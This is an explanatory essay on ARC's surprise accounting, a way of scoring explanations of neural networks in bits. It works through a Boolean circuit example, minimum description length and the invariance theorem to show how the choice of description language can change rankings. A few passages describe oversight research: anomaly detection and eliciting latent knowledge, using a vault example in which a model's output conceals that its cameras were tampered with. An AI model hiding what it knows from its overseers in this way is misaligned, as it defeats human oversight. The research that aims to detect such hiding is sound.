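# How the Description Language Affects Surprise Accounting for Explanations of Neural Networks

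## Scoring an explanation in bits

Surprise accounting is a method for grading explanations of what a neural network does. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, researchers have to work backward from them to explain why a trained network behaves as it does. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and researchers in the field do not agree on what would count as a finished explanation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, offered an answer in June 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. An explanation's score is the number of bits it takes to state it plus the bits of surprise that remain once one has it,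 and a lower total is better.

The number of bits needed to state a fact depends on the description language, so one that takes one bit in one language may take ten in another. The choice of language may be harmless, or it may determine which of two explanations scores better.

### Surprise, codes and distributions

In information theory, the surprise (or surprisal) of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. An event with a 1 in 1,024 chance, such as ten heads in a row, has a surprise of 10 bits, and an event that is certain to happen has none. Because of the logarithm, the surprise of two events together is the surprise of the first plus the surprise of the second given the first.

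Code lengths follow the same arithmetic. Suppose someone has to report which of four outcomes occurred, using strings of 0s and 1s called codewords. No codeword can be the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. Here are two codes that meet this condition.

| Outcome | First code | Length | Implied probability | Second code | Length | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
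| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 00 | 2 | 1/4 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 01 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 11 | 2 | 1/4 |

A fraction 2^(−l) of all long binary strings begin with a given word of length l, and no string can begin with two different words of the code. The fractions therefore cannot add up to more than 1, which is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, a code exists for any list of lengths whose fractions sum to 1 or less. For both codes in the table, the fractions sum to exactly 1. Shortening A's word from two bits to one doubles its fraction, which is offset by longer words for C and D.

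Because the shares add up to 1, they can be treated as probabilities. Using the first code amounts to assuming the distribution 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8. Under that distribution, the first code gives the shortest messages, averaging 1.75 bits compared with 2 for the second. (When probabilities are not powers of one half, a real code needs lengths rounded up to whole bits. Surprise accounting uses −log₂ p without rounding.) Choosing a description language is therefore equivalent to choosing a probability distribution over the things one might have to describe. Someone who objects that the first code makes D's description too long is disputing the assumption that D is improbable.

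### Explaining without proving

The explanations ARC wants to score are not proofs. The 2024 post appeared alongside a study by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who trained a small network on an algorithmic task and then wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. One proof checks every possible input, which gives a perfect bound but makes the proof extremely long. Another states only that accuracy is at least 0 percent. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length. ARC took this as good evidence that short proofs are explanatory, but still concluded that provable guarantees will not work for large networks. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behavior in question, and proving that structure is absent is very hard.

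The digits of pi show how hard a proof can be to find. Émile Borel conjectured in 1909 that each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of pi's decimal expansion, and according to *Digits of pi* (2025) nobody has proved it. Peter Trueb checked about 22.5 trillion digits in 2016 and found every frequency within two standard deviations of a tenth, which is good evidence about those digits but doesn't prove anything about the rest. Yet almost anyone would guess that a tenth of the digits are zeros, because they would treat the digits as uniformly random when no one has pointed out a pattern. This reasoning is a heuristic explanation in ARC's sense, because it assumes no structure by default and gives a best guess based on any structure people have pointed out.

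Such a guess can be revised. A 2024 research update from ARC gives the example of guessing the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the guess to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90.

Revisions can be much larger than that. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the common mathematical practice of multiplying the probabilities of two events when nothing is known about how they are related. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs (x, x+2) below N in which both numbers are prime. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30 percent, mainly because x+2 is odd whenever x is. The same rule gives the same estimate for pairs (x, x+1),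 but there it fails completely, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would take in such arguments and return a best guess at every stage, whereas a proof checker returns no verdict until it has a proof. They know of no program that meets even their short list of coherence conditions.

### The two terms of the score

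Some heuristic explanations are better than others, and this is where the bits come in. The formula in ARC's post is:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term is the surprise of the explanation itself, which ARC describes as the number of times the explanation "just 'work[ed] out' for no apparent reason", or as its number of free parameters. The second term, the residual surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the behavior would occur by chance, given the information in the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are measured in bits, so one can add them.

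Pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime make a convenient test. The formula N/ln²N predicts about 5,200 such pairs below one million, but the only one is (2, 3). Under the independence assumption, the absence of the others has a surprise of more than 7,000 bits. Stating that every second number is even takes only a few bits in any reasonable language and removes this surprise.

ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing among statistical models. In bits, the BIC of a model amounts to (k/2) log₂ n − log₂ L, where k is the number of free parameters, n the number of data points and L the probability the fitted model gives to the data. The second term is a residual surprise. The first term counts the bits used to state the model, and every parameter adds the same number, which is 5 bits with 1,024 data points. Beliefs about which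 parameter values are likely would also change the count, but by an amount that does not grow with n, and the BIC leaves it out. Surprise accounting has no such fixed rate, so someone has to decide how many bits to count for each noticed fact.

When a network has memorized a list of facts, ARC accepts the list itself as an explanation of the network's answers unless another explanation has a lower total in bits. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A lookup table takes 1,000 bits to state and leaves no surprise, so its total is no better than having no explanation at all. Now suppose someone finds a rule in the network that takes 50 bits to state and correctly predicts 990 of the answers, giving each of its predictions a probability of 99 percent. The residual surprise is about 81 bits and the total about 131, so the rule is a much better explanation than the table.

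A real network, though a tiny one, appears in ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of small models that ARC has tried to understand completely. It has 10 weights, reads two numbers and has to point to the smaller, and it errs about once in 13,000 tries. The difference between its two outputs is a linear function of the inputs in each of six regions. To explain the accuracy, ARC first rescales the network into an equivalent one, which costs nothing because the step would work for any weights. Then come the facts that could have been otherwise:

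- the signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of 4 weights exceeds 1 in size (14 bits);
- which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions (4 bits);
- the near-equality of the two coefficients in the remaining two regions, to one part in 2¹¹ (about 22 bits).

The calculation is then close to exact, so there is almost no residual surprise, and the total is about 40 bits. ARC compares this with the amount of optimization that went into the network. If only one in 2⁴⁰ candidate networks would have done as well, training has supplied 40 bits of selection, and an explanation with a total surprise of 40 bits leaves nothing to account for. ARC calls this full understanding, and thinks that the 10-weight network "plausibly" qualifies. The same region-by-region method would fail on a deep network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and checking them would soon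 take more bits than the weights contain. ARC more or less claims full understanding of a 32-weight model, but makes no such claim for one with 432 weights.

### How the score differs from minimum description length

The formula has the same form as a two-part code in statistics, which first describes a hypothesis and then uses it to describe the data. For example, a string of 1,000 binary digits takes 1,000 bits to write out in full. If 100 of the digits are ones, we can instead give the number of ones (10 bits) and then specify which of the strings with that many ones it is (about 464 bits), for a total of about 474 bits. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best hypothesis is the one that makes this total smallest.

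Surprise accounting adds the same two quantities as MDL, but for a different purpose. MDL holds the data fixed and selects a model. Given a table of a network's inputs and outputs, it picks the simplest program that reproduces the table, and that program may have nothing in common with the network. ARC's example is a Boolean circuit that outputs TRUE on every input. MDL would replace it with a circuit that ignores its inputs, which doesn't explain why the original circuit, with its particular gates, never outputs FALSE. Surprise accounting takes the circuit or network as given, and the explanation has to be about it. For the 10-weight network, ARC built a simpler alternative by hand, with every weight equal to +1 or −1. The alternative makes no errors, but it doesn't explain how the trained network works.

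Applying MDL to the weights themselves would not close the gap, because the shortest code would still have to reproduce every weight in full. Ten weights at 32 bits each take 320 bits if they do not compress, while the 40-bit tally covers only the facts about the weights that the accuracy depends on. Counting the bits for those facts requires a distribution over the networks one might have had instead, which ARC calls a reference class.

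### What ARC wanted the score for

ARC does not expect people to read most of the explanations it hopes to find. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggested that an explanation of one behavior of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, might itself need up to 175 billion parameters, far too many for a person to judge by eye. With a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, though, finding it becomes a search with an objective that a computer can easily evaluate. The 2024 post proposes setting up a generic explanation with free parameters and tuning them to minimize total surprise while the network itself is in training. The tuning would use gradient descent, the method of small repeated improvements that also trains the networks. Under this plan, the score alone would determine which explanation is selected, so a defect in the score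 would lead to defective explanations. In an October 2024 overview, ARC called surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details".

The explanations are meant to be used afterward to detect when a model produces its usual output for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Ordinarily the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief swaps in a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. ARC later described a test for such cases, which takes the arguments that explain why the model's error is low on its training data and uses them alone to estimate its error on a new input. If the estimate is high but the model does well, it does well for some other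 reason, and the input should be flagged.

The vault also illustrates what ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting information that a model has but does not reveal in its output. A model that predicts the tampering in detail has the information that the diamond is gone, but it outputs a picture of a diamond. An explanation helps only if it is specific enough to distinguish a real diamond from a doctored camera. It therefore matters a good deal which explanation ranks first, because a coarse one that covers both cases would be useless here even if it had the lower total.

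By January 2026, ARC had shifted to judging its estimates mostly by their error for a given amount of computation, with the goal of outperforming random sampling, though it kept surprise accounting as its standard for full understanding. Later that year, an ARC researcher wrote in an overview that the detection of unusual causes was "mostly on the back burner". ARC's larger aim has not changed. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back in 2026 to run the organization, still describes its plan as finding mechanistic explanations of trained networks and using them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, though he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is tractable.

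### Three things that need a language

Every number in the 40-bit total depends on a probability distribution that someone chose. The network has five positive and five negative weights. If both signs are assumed equally likely, each sign takes one bit, for a total of 10 bits. If nine weights in ten are expected to be positive, the same signs take about 17 bits, even though the network and the content of the explanation are unchanged.

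Besides weights, an explanation of a larger network has to describe features, which are the directions or patterns in the network's internal activity that the explanation treats as units. It also has to describe its argument, including which correlations to follow, which to ignore, and in what order to combine them. Each of these three can be described in many languages, and switching languages can add bits to one explanation and remove them from a rival. The switch can change which explanation scores better, but only if it changes their relative scores by more than the gap between them.

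## One circuit scored in several languages

The worked example in the 2024 post is small enough to score by hand in several languages. In it, ARC explains the behavior of a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that pass along TRUE and FALSE values. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE.

The circuit has eight inputs. In its top half, a tree of seven AND and OR gates combines them in pairs, with four gates in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. The bottom half is another tree of the same shape with the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins the halves. Some wires have NOT gates, in no obvious pattern. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

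### From 256 bits to 23

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the residual surprise is 256 bits. The first term of the score, for the explanation itself, is 0 bits.

The easiest feature to notice is the final OR gate. It outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three times in four. ARC counts 1 bit for noticing an OR where there could have been an AND. Each TRUE then has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and the total for this OR explanation is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

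The NOT gates follow a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, making 15 pairs if we count the two inputs of the final gate as a pair. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one member has a NOT. In each of the other seven, either both members have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair.

The two halves now tend slightly to disagree. The paired signals entering the first gates are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1, and each layer of gates halves the correlation. ARC leaves the short proof as an exercise. Let TRUE be +1 and FALSE be −1, and let the paired inputs have correlation −c. The product of the outputs of the top gate and its counterpart averages −(1 + c)²/4 if the gates are of different kinds and (1 − c)²/4 if they are of the same kind. The explanation does not yet include anything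 about the kinds of gates, so the two cases are equally likely, and the mean of the two values is −c/2.

After three layers the correlation is −1/8, which raises the chance that the final OR outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125 and lowers the residual surprise to 91.17 bits. With the 1 bit for the final OR, the NOT explanation totals 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits, an improvement of less than a tenth of a bit.

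The last pattern is that each AND gate in the top half corresponds to an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, swapping ANDs and ORs and negating the inputs negates the output, so the bottom half is the negation of the top. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, which makes the final OR always TRUE. The full explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

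### Why the OR gate costs one bit

A reader of the post asked why noticing the OR takes only 1 bit, since the explanation must also specify which gate is being described. Hilton replied that the 1 bit was "based on the somewhat arbitrary choice to consider only OR and AND gates". Identifying one of 15 gates would take about 3.9 bits, but all three explanations mention the final OR, so including these bits would not change their ranking.

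The surprise calculation uses a reference class of circuits in which each two-input gate is randomly an AND or an OR, and each wire into such a gate randomly has a NOT or doesn't. Hilton called the arbitrariness of the reference class an obstruction to formalizing both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. He mentioned a forthcoming paper on the subject but said the core issue remained unresolved. ARC would also like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes.

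The problem came up again in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (October 2024), where Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried to state precisely the idea that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version required the errors to average zero over a distribution of problems. They thought its greatest weakness was perhaps the "seemingly arbitrary" choice of distribution. They wanted a "distribution-free" account but had no candidate that satisfied them. In 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that the organization still had no good way to encode every type of structure, and that its best guess was to use some form of compression.

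*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that someone can use a code without believing that the data came from the matching distribution, or even that a true distribution exists. But when the data do come from that distribution, the matching code is the shortest on average. Hilton built the top half of this circuit by choosing its gates and NOTs at random, then copied and negated it to make the bottom half. So 1 bit per choice is the right code length for the top half. We can't justify a code this way for a trained network, because it wasn't built by random choices from a known distribution.

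### The same circuit at other prices

The scores below are original calculations that ARC did not publish. They use the same explanations of the same circuit and, except where noted, the residual surprise ARC estimated.

The NOT explanation has a lower total than the OR explanation only if its pattern of NOTs takes less than 106.25 − 91.17 = 15.08 bits. In ARC's language, the pattern takes 15 bits. If each wire instead has a NOT with probability 0.3, two paired wires match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 and differ with probability 0.42. Seven matches and eight differences then add up to 7 × 0.786 + 8 × 1.252 ≈ 15.5 bits, which raises the NOT explanation's total to about 106.7 bits, above the OR explanation's. (Rarer NOTs also make the two halves slightly alike by default, which adds 0.01 bits to the OR explanation.) The OR explanation has the lower total whenever the probability of a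 NOT is below about 0.40 or above about 0.60.

If we let the circuit itself set the probability, we have a family of distributions, one for each possible probability. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains why a family does not yet determine a code. We need a universal code, which merges the family into a single distribution and does nearly as well as its best member. A simple one for the 15 pairs first gives the number of matches (16 possibilities, 4 bits) and then identifies the seven matching pairs (6,435 possibilities, 12.65 bits). The pattern now takes 16.65 bits, and the NOT explanation is behind again, at 108.82 bits.

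The set of available gates is also a choice. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues defined circuits with gates such as AND, OR and XOR (TRUE when exactly one input is). There are 16 functions of two inputs. If each is equally likely, and each gate absorbs any NOTs on its wires, then every bottom gate has to be the one function in 16 that mirrors its counterpart. Seven such gates take 28 bits. The final gate only has to output TRUE when its inputs differ, which 4 of the 16 functions do, so it adds 2 bits. The full explanation comes to 30 bits, while the OR explanation, which now needs 4 bits to specify the OR, comes to 110.25.

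The same definition labels each gate with the two earlier nodes it reads. ARC takes this wiring as given and counts no surprise for the fact that both halves have the same shape and read the same inputs in the same places. Suppose instead that each gate's two nodes were drawn at random from those before it, with the eight inputs listed first, then the top half, then the bottom half. There are 105 possible pairs for the first bottom gate, 210 for the last bottom gate, and 231 for the final gate. The right wiring for all eight gates then adds about 58.5 bits of surprise, the largest addition so far, and raises the full explanation to 81.5 bits. The OR explanation doesn't depend on this wiring, so it stays at 107.25 bits.

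A language can also describe the full explanation in fewer bits. The NOT pattern is uniform within each layer, so it takes one bit per layer, or 4 bits in total. One more bit covers the rule that every bottom gate is the opposite kind from its counterpart, and the final OR takes another. That makes 6 bits, plus about one more to indicate that the circuit is regular enough for this shorthand. The NOT explanation improves too, to 96.17 bits, which is now 11 bits better than the OR explanation.

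| Language | OR explanation | NOT explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's | 107.25 | 107.17 | 23 |
| NOTs have probability 0.3 | 107.26 | 107.69 | 23.5 |
| Number of matching pairs comes first | 107.25 | 108.82 | 24.65 |
| 16 kinds of gate, which absorb the NOTs | 110.25 | – | 30 |
| Wiring costs bits too | 107.25 | 165.7 | 81.5 |
| One bit per layer, one rule for the gates | 107.25 | 96.17 | 6 |

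The most extreme language has a single word for "mirrored by De Morgan's laws". If that word has a probability of one half, the mirroring takes 1 bit and the final OR takes another, so the full explanation is very short. By the Kraft inequality, other descriptions have to get longer to make room, but here only by 1 bit. The stronger objection is that fewer than half of all circuits are mirrored, and nobody would have put the word in the language without having seen this circuit.

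### What would unseat the full explanation

The full explanation has the lowest total in every row of the table, but that would change in a language where each gate takes enough bits. If the NOT pattern still takes 15 bits and each gate takes g bits, the full explanation, which mentions eight gates, totals 15 + 8g. The OR explanation mentions one gate and totals g + 106.25. The OR explanation has the lower total once 7g exceeds 91.25, or when g is a little over 13. That would take a library of more than about 2¹³, or 8,000, equally likely kinds of gate, which nobody would arrive at by accident because only 16 functions of two inputs exist.

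The result is much easier to change by counting fewer inputs as data. Each input adds 0.415 bits to the OR explanation and nothing to the full one, which takes 22 more bits to state. Since 22/0.415 is just over 53, the OR explanation has the lower total if fewer than 54 of the 256 inputs are counted. If describing the wiring takes bits too, the threshold rises to about 194 inputs. Leaving out just two of the 256 inputs is enough to reverse the order of the OR and NOT explanations. For a circuit this small, one can count every input, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so someone has to decide how many to count.

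There is a deeper problem with the 256 bits. They come from treating the outputs as 256 separate coin flips, and circuits in ARC's own reference class do not behave that way. Let c be the chance that two paired signals are never both FALSE. At the inputs c is 1/2, because it takes a NOT on exactly one of the two wires. Now consider a pair of gates:

- Two AND gates can always both output FALSE.
- Two OR gates never do so if at least one of their two pairs of inputs has the property.
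- An AND and an OR never do so if both pairs of inputs have it.

The chance for the gates' outputs is therefore ¼(1 − (1 − c)²) + ½c², and random NOTs on the wires leave it unchanged. It falls from 0.5 to 0.31 after one layer, 0.18 after two and 0.098 after three. The final gate is an OR half the time, so about 4.9 percent of the circuits in the reference class always output TRUE, which gives that behavior a surprise of about 4.3 bits.

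Anyone who worked out this probability could leave the circuit unexplained, score it at 4.3 bits and rank that above the full explanation, which scores 23. The calculation uses no information about individual gates, and ARC counted no bits for a step of that general kind when it explained its 10-weight network. But the calculation is a poor explanation. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* considers Bayesian calculations like this one, which are fully explicit for circuits of a fixed size with a uniform prior, and points out that if a property can hold for either of two reasons, the calculation averages over both. Almost none of the always-TRUE circuits in the class have mirrored halves. A circuit is also always TRUE if, for example, one input reaches the final gate through OR gates alone, unnegated in one half and negated in the other. The average therefore doesn't show why this particular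 circuit never outputs FALSE.

So the full explanation's lead depends both on how many bits each gate adds and on ARC's presumption about behavior, that outputs are independent until someone points out a connection. An exact average over the reference class would violate that presumption.

### The margin

The margin is the difference in total surprise between the best explanation and a rival. In ARC's language, the full explanation has a margin of 84.25 bits over the OR explanation. If nobody had noticed the pattern in the gates, the NOT explanation would have been the best available, with a margin of 0.08 bits.

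Adding the same number of bits to both explanations leaves the margin between them unchanged. In ARC's scheme, the final OR could add 100 bits instead of 1 without changing the order of the three explanations that include it. A small change in how common NOTs are is enough to erase a margin of 0.08 bits, so no argument about the circuit should depend on it. Counting the bits for the wiring shrinks the 84-bit margin by more than two thirds, but the margin stays positive under every scoring in the table.

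*Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023), which looks for recurring patterns of connections in networks, uses the no-hypercompression inequality to read a margin as a level of statistical confidence. If the data come from one model, the chance that another given model compresses them better by K bits or more is at most 2^(−K). For a margin of 84 bits the bound is below 10⁻²⁵, and for 0.08 bits it is about 0.95, which is practically no evidence.

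The smaller number is a fair measure of the NOT explanation, but the larger one is an overstatement. The bound assumes that the rival code was fixed before anyone saw the data, which would not be true of a language with a special word for mirrored circuits. It also assumes that the data come from the first model. In the OR explanation's model the outputs are independent, but of the circuits in the reference class that end in an OR, nearly 10 percent always output TRUE. The 84 bits are better read as how much languages can disagree about description lengths before the ranking changes.

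The margins between explanations also depend on the size of the problem. The same kind of circuit with 16 inputs has 65,536 cases to account for but only 31 pairs of wires. The correlation between the halves falls to −1/16, so the NOT pattern saves only 0.03 bits per case, but that adds up to about 1,950 bits over all the cases. The NOT and OR explanations were nearly tied at eight inputs, but with 16 the NOT explanation is ahead by about 1,900 bits. Changing the probability of a NOT from 0.5 to 0.3 would add less than 1 bit to the NOT explanation's total surprise.

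More data helps separate two explanations only if they differ in how well they predict. If they leave the same residual surprise, their scores differ only by the difference in their description lengths, however many inputs we count. Whether another language can reverse their ranking then depends on how much the length of the same statement can differ between the two languages. Where a translation constant between the languages exists, it limits that difference.

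## What the invariance theorem guarantees and what it leaves open

The invariance theorem, which dates from the 1960s, limits how much description lengths can differ between any two full programming languages. This limit is the usual reason for thinking that the choice of language does not matter much.

### An interpreter as a prefix

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, contrasts a string of one million ones, which a very short program can print, with a random string, which no program can print unless it is about as long as one that lists the digits. An explanation written as a string also has a Kolmogorov complexity. If the description language is a programming language, this complexity is the explanation cost.

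The complexity depends on the machine U that runs the programs, so we write it K_U(x). The machine has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other machine V once it has read a suitable string, called an interpreter for V. Let c(V→U) be the length of the shortest interpreter for V that runs on U. The invariance theorem is the inequality

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(V→U)

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) proves it in a few lines. The proof puts the interpreter in front of the shortest program that prints x on V. Machine U runs the interpreter, simulates V on the rest of the input, and prints x. The length of this combined program is exactly the right-hand side, so the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. The same interpreter works for every x, so c(V→U) is a constant. It is called the translation constant from V to U, and c(U→V) is the constant for the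 opposite direction.

### From lengths to rankings

Suppose explanation A beats explanation B by D bits on machine V. Each explanation includes a rule for computing the probability of the behavior, so the residual surprise is the same on every machine and only the explanation costs change. On U, A's total can be higher by at most c(V→U). B's total can be lower by at most c(U→V), because otherwise we could translate B's new description back to V and get one shorter than the shortest. A's margin on U is therefore at least

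D − c(V→U) − c(U→V)

and A still wins whenever D is greater than the sum of the two translation constants.

Only an unusual language would change the margin by the whole sum. If the shortest way to state each explanation on U is to put the interpreter in front, both totals rise by the same amount and the margin doesn't change. B gains on A only if U has a shorter way of stating B that doesn't also shorten A. So a margin smaller than the sum may well survive a change of language, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

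The theorem also leaves open which explanation is best, because it bounds only the length of the best description. Suppose explanation A totals 100 bits on V and B totals 103, while on U they total 104 and 101. Switching from V to U changes the best total by only one bit, but the best explanation changes from A to B. This change is harmless if we only want to know how far the behavior can be compressed, but it matters to ARC, which wants to use the best explanation to detect unusual causes.

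The invariance theorem's guarantee applies to the true minimum description lengths, which we don't know. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so, as Hutter notes, people have to approximate it. The bits we count for A and B are the lengths of the shortest descriptions anyone has found, and a shorter description of B may turn up later.

### Why the constant does not wash out

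Müller makes the usual argument that a fixed constant hardly matters if the strings are long enough. This argument works well for Ray Solomonoff's prediction method. The method gives every program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the programs that fit the symbols so far. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant number of errors, which is negligible over an endless sequence.

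A trained network gives a finite sequence of outputs to predict. ARC's circuit, for example, has only 256 inputs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that if a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the error bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. With a shortest program of 300 bits, the method could get all 256 outputs wrong and still satisfy the bound.

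When two explanations leave the same residual surprise, counting more inputs of a larger network doesn't help, because the margin between them stays fixed rather than growing past the constant.

The constant also has no upper limit. Müller shows this with a machine he calls U_bad, which he builds from an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million random bits. If the first bit of the input is 0, U_bad prints s, and if it is 1, U_bad runs the rest of the input as U_nice would. U_bad is therefore universal, but s now has a one-bit description, and every other string's shortest description is only one bit longer than on U_nice.

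The same trick can give any explanation the lowest total. For the network that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a lookup table totaled 1,000 bits and a rule about 131. Suppose the answers have no pattern that would shorten the table further. On a machine that has a one-bit name for the table, the table totals 1 bit and the rule 132. Simulating the old machine on the new one takes one bit, but simulating the new machine on the old one takes the whole table, or about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows the reversal because these two constants sum to more than 1,000 bits, which exceeds the rule's original margin of about 869.

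Allowing only machines that have short interpreters in both directions can still admit problematic ones, as Leike and Hutter's results show. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For an arbitrary computable policy, they built a machine that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any departure. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects a reward above some small threshold ε. It never learns that the penalty isn't real, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out.

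This machine can be quite close to the original. It needs about −log₂ ε bits to imitate the original, which is 10 bits for a threshold ε of 1/1,024. In the other direction, the interpreter has to specify the original machine, the threshold and the policy, and a policy such as doing nothing takes few bits. The ranking bound protects explanations with large margins, while AIXI has no such protection. But when a procedure has to pick one winner without further evidence, a few bits of bias can decide the result.

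### The search for a natural machine

Hutter calls identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. Most people would agree that U_nice is more natural than U_bad, but it is difficult to say why without already assuming a preferred machine.

Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. It takes one bit to make U_bad behave like U_nice, but about a million to make U_nice behave like U_bad. He turned this into a random walk between machines. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it behaves like some other machine, the one that would give the same outputs without that first bit. If that machine is also universal, the walk can move to it, and the next bit moves the walk again. (If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one.) The walk should visit machines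 that are easy to imitate often. If it came to spend a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights, and averaging over all machines with these weights would give every string a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

The walk doesn't settle into a stable distribution over machines. Müller constructed an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into the next machine unless all i bits are zeros. The chance of moving on is 1 − 2^(−i), which quickly approaches 1 as i grows. Multiplying these chances together gives about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least a 28 percent chance of never coming back. In the long run, the share of time spent at any given machine is zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

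He also gives a second proof, which explains more. He applies a computable one-to-one relabeling of strings, such as swapping all 0s and 1s, to the outputs of every machine. An interpreter that lets one machine imitate another still works after the relabeling, so the interpreters' lengths don't change. A method that depends only on how machines imitate each other must therefore give a string the same probability as its relabeled version. Different relabelings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1 or less unless they are all zero.

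Some smaller collections of machines do have natural weights. In Müller's example, every machine in the collection resets to one fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. But someone has to choose that string and that machine, and relabeling the outputs of the whole collection gives another collection that works just as well.

Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail. He gives the example of a box of gas, whose state we can write down with the positions first or the velocities first. A network's weights raise the same problem, since we can list them row by row or column by column. His conclusion goes further than his theorems, which are about his random walk, but his argument is convincing for any method that treats all computable encodings alike. A method could avoid this problem by using facts about what the strings stand for,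 but those facts would have to come from outside the theory of computation.

### Interpreters that people have written

A defender of the theorem can answer that nobody describes networks in U_bad, and that the languages people use have short interpreters for one another, so large margins are safe in practice. We can check how short these interpreters are, because programmers have competed to write the smallest ones. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, reports that Leonid Levin, another founder of the field, wanted a measure of complexity that would differ from other natural measures by at most a few hundred bits. Tromp reached that range with lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function, and combinatory logic, which builds every program from two basic symbols. He compares both with Brainfuck, which has eight instructions, and with Roger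 Penrose's universal Turing machine.

An entry on the website of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, includes an interpreter for Tromp's lambda calculus written in 650 bytes (5,200 bits) of C.

| Language interpreted | Language of the interpreter | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Lambda calculus | 124 |
| Lambda calculus | Lambda calculus | 210 |
| Combinatory logic | Combinatory logic | 263 |
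| Brainfuck | Brainfuck | 1,269 |
| Lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| Turing machines | Turing machine | 5,495 |

Where the two languages in a row differ, the size is an upper limit on a translation constant. The other rows show roughly how large an interpreter is. Justine (2022), a programmer who wrote even smaller interpreters for lambda calculus, suggested putting a 383-byte one in front of compressed files so that anyone could open them, just as the proof of the invariance theorem puts an interpreter in front of a program.

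These constants are small compared with a modern network, but not compared with ARC's worked examples. The 23-bit explanation of ARC's circuit has an 84.25-bit advantage over the OR explanation. Tromp's smallest interpreter is longer than that, and it covers only one direction. ARC's whole explanation of its 10-weight network comes to about 40 bits, less than a third of the smallest interpreter. A change of language could move that total by a whole translation constant, enough to change the result of ARC's test for full understanding.

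The defense works much better for the 16-input version of the circuit. The full explanation takes 47 bits (31 for the NOTs, 15 for the gates and 1 for the final OR), while the OR explanation takes about 27,200. Even if each translation needed an interpreter as long as Penrose's machine, the two interpreters would add only about 11,000 bits, and the full explanation would still have a much lower total.

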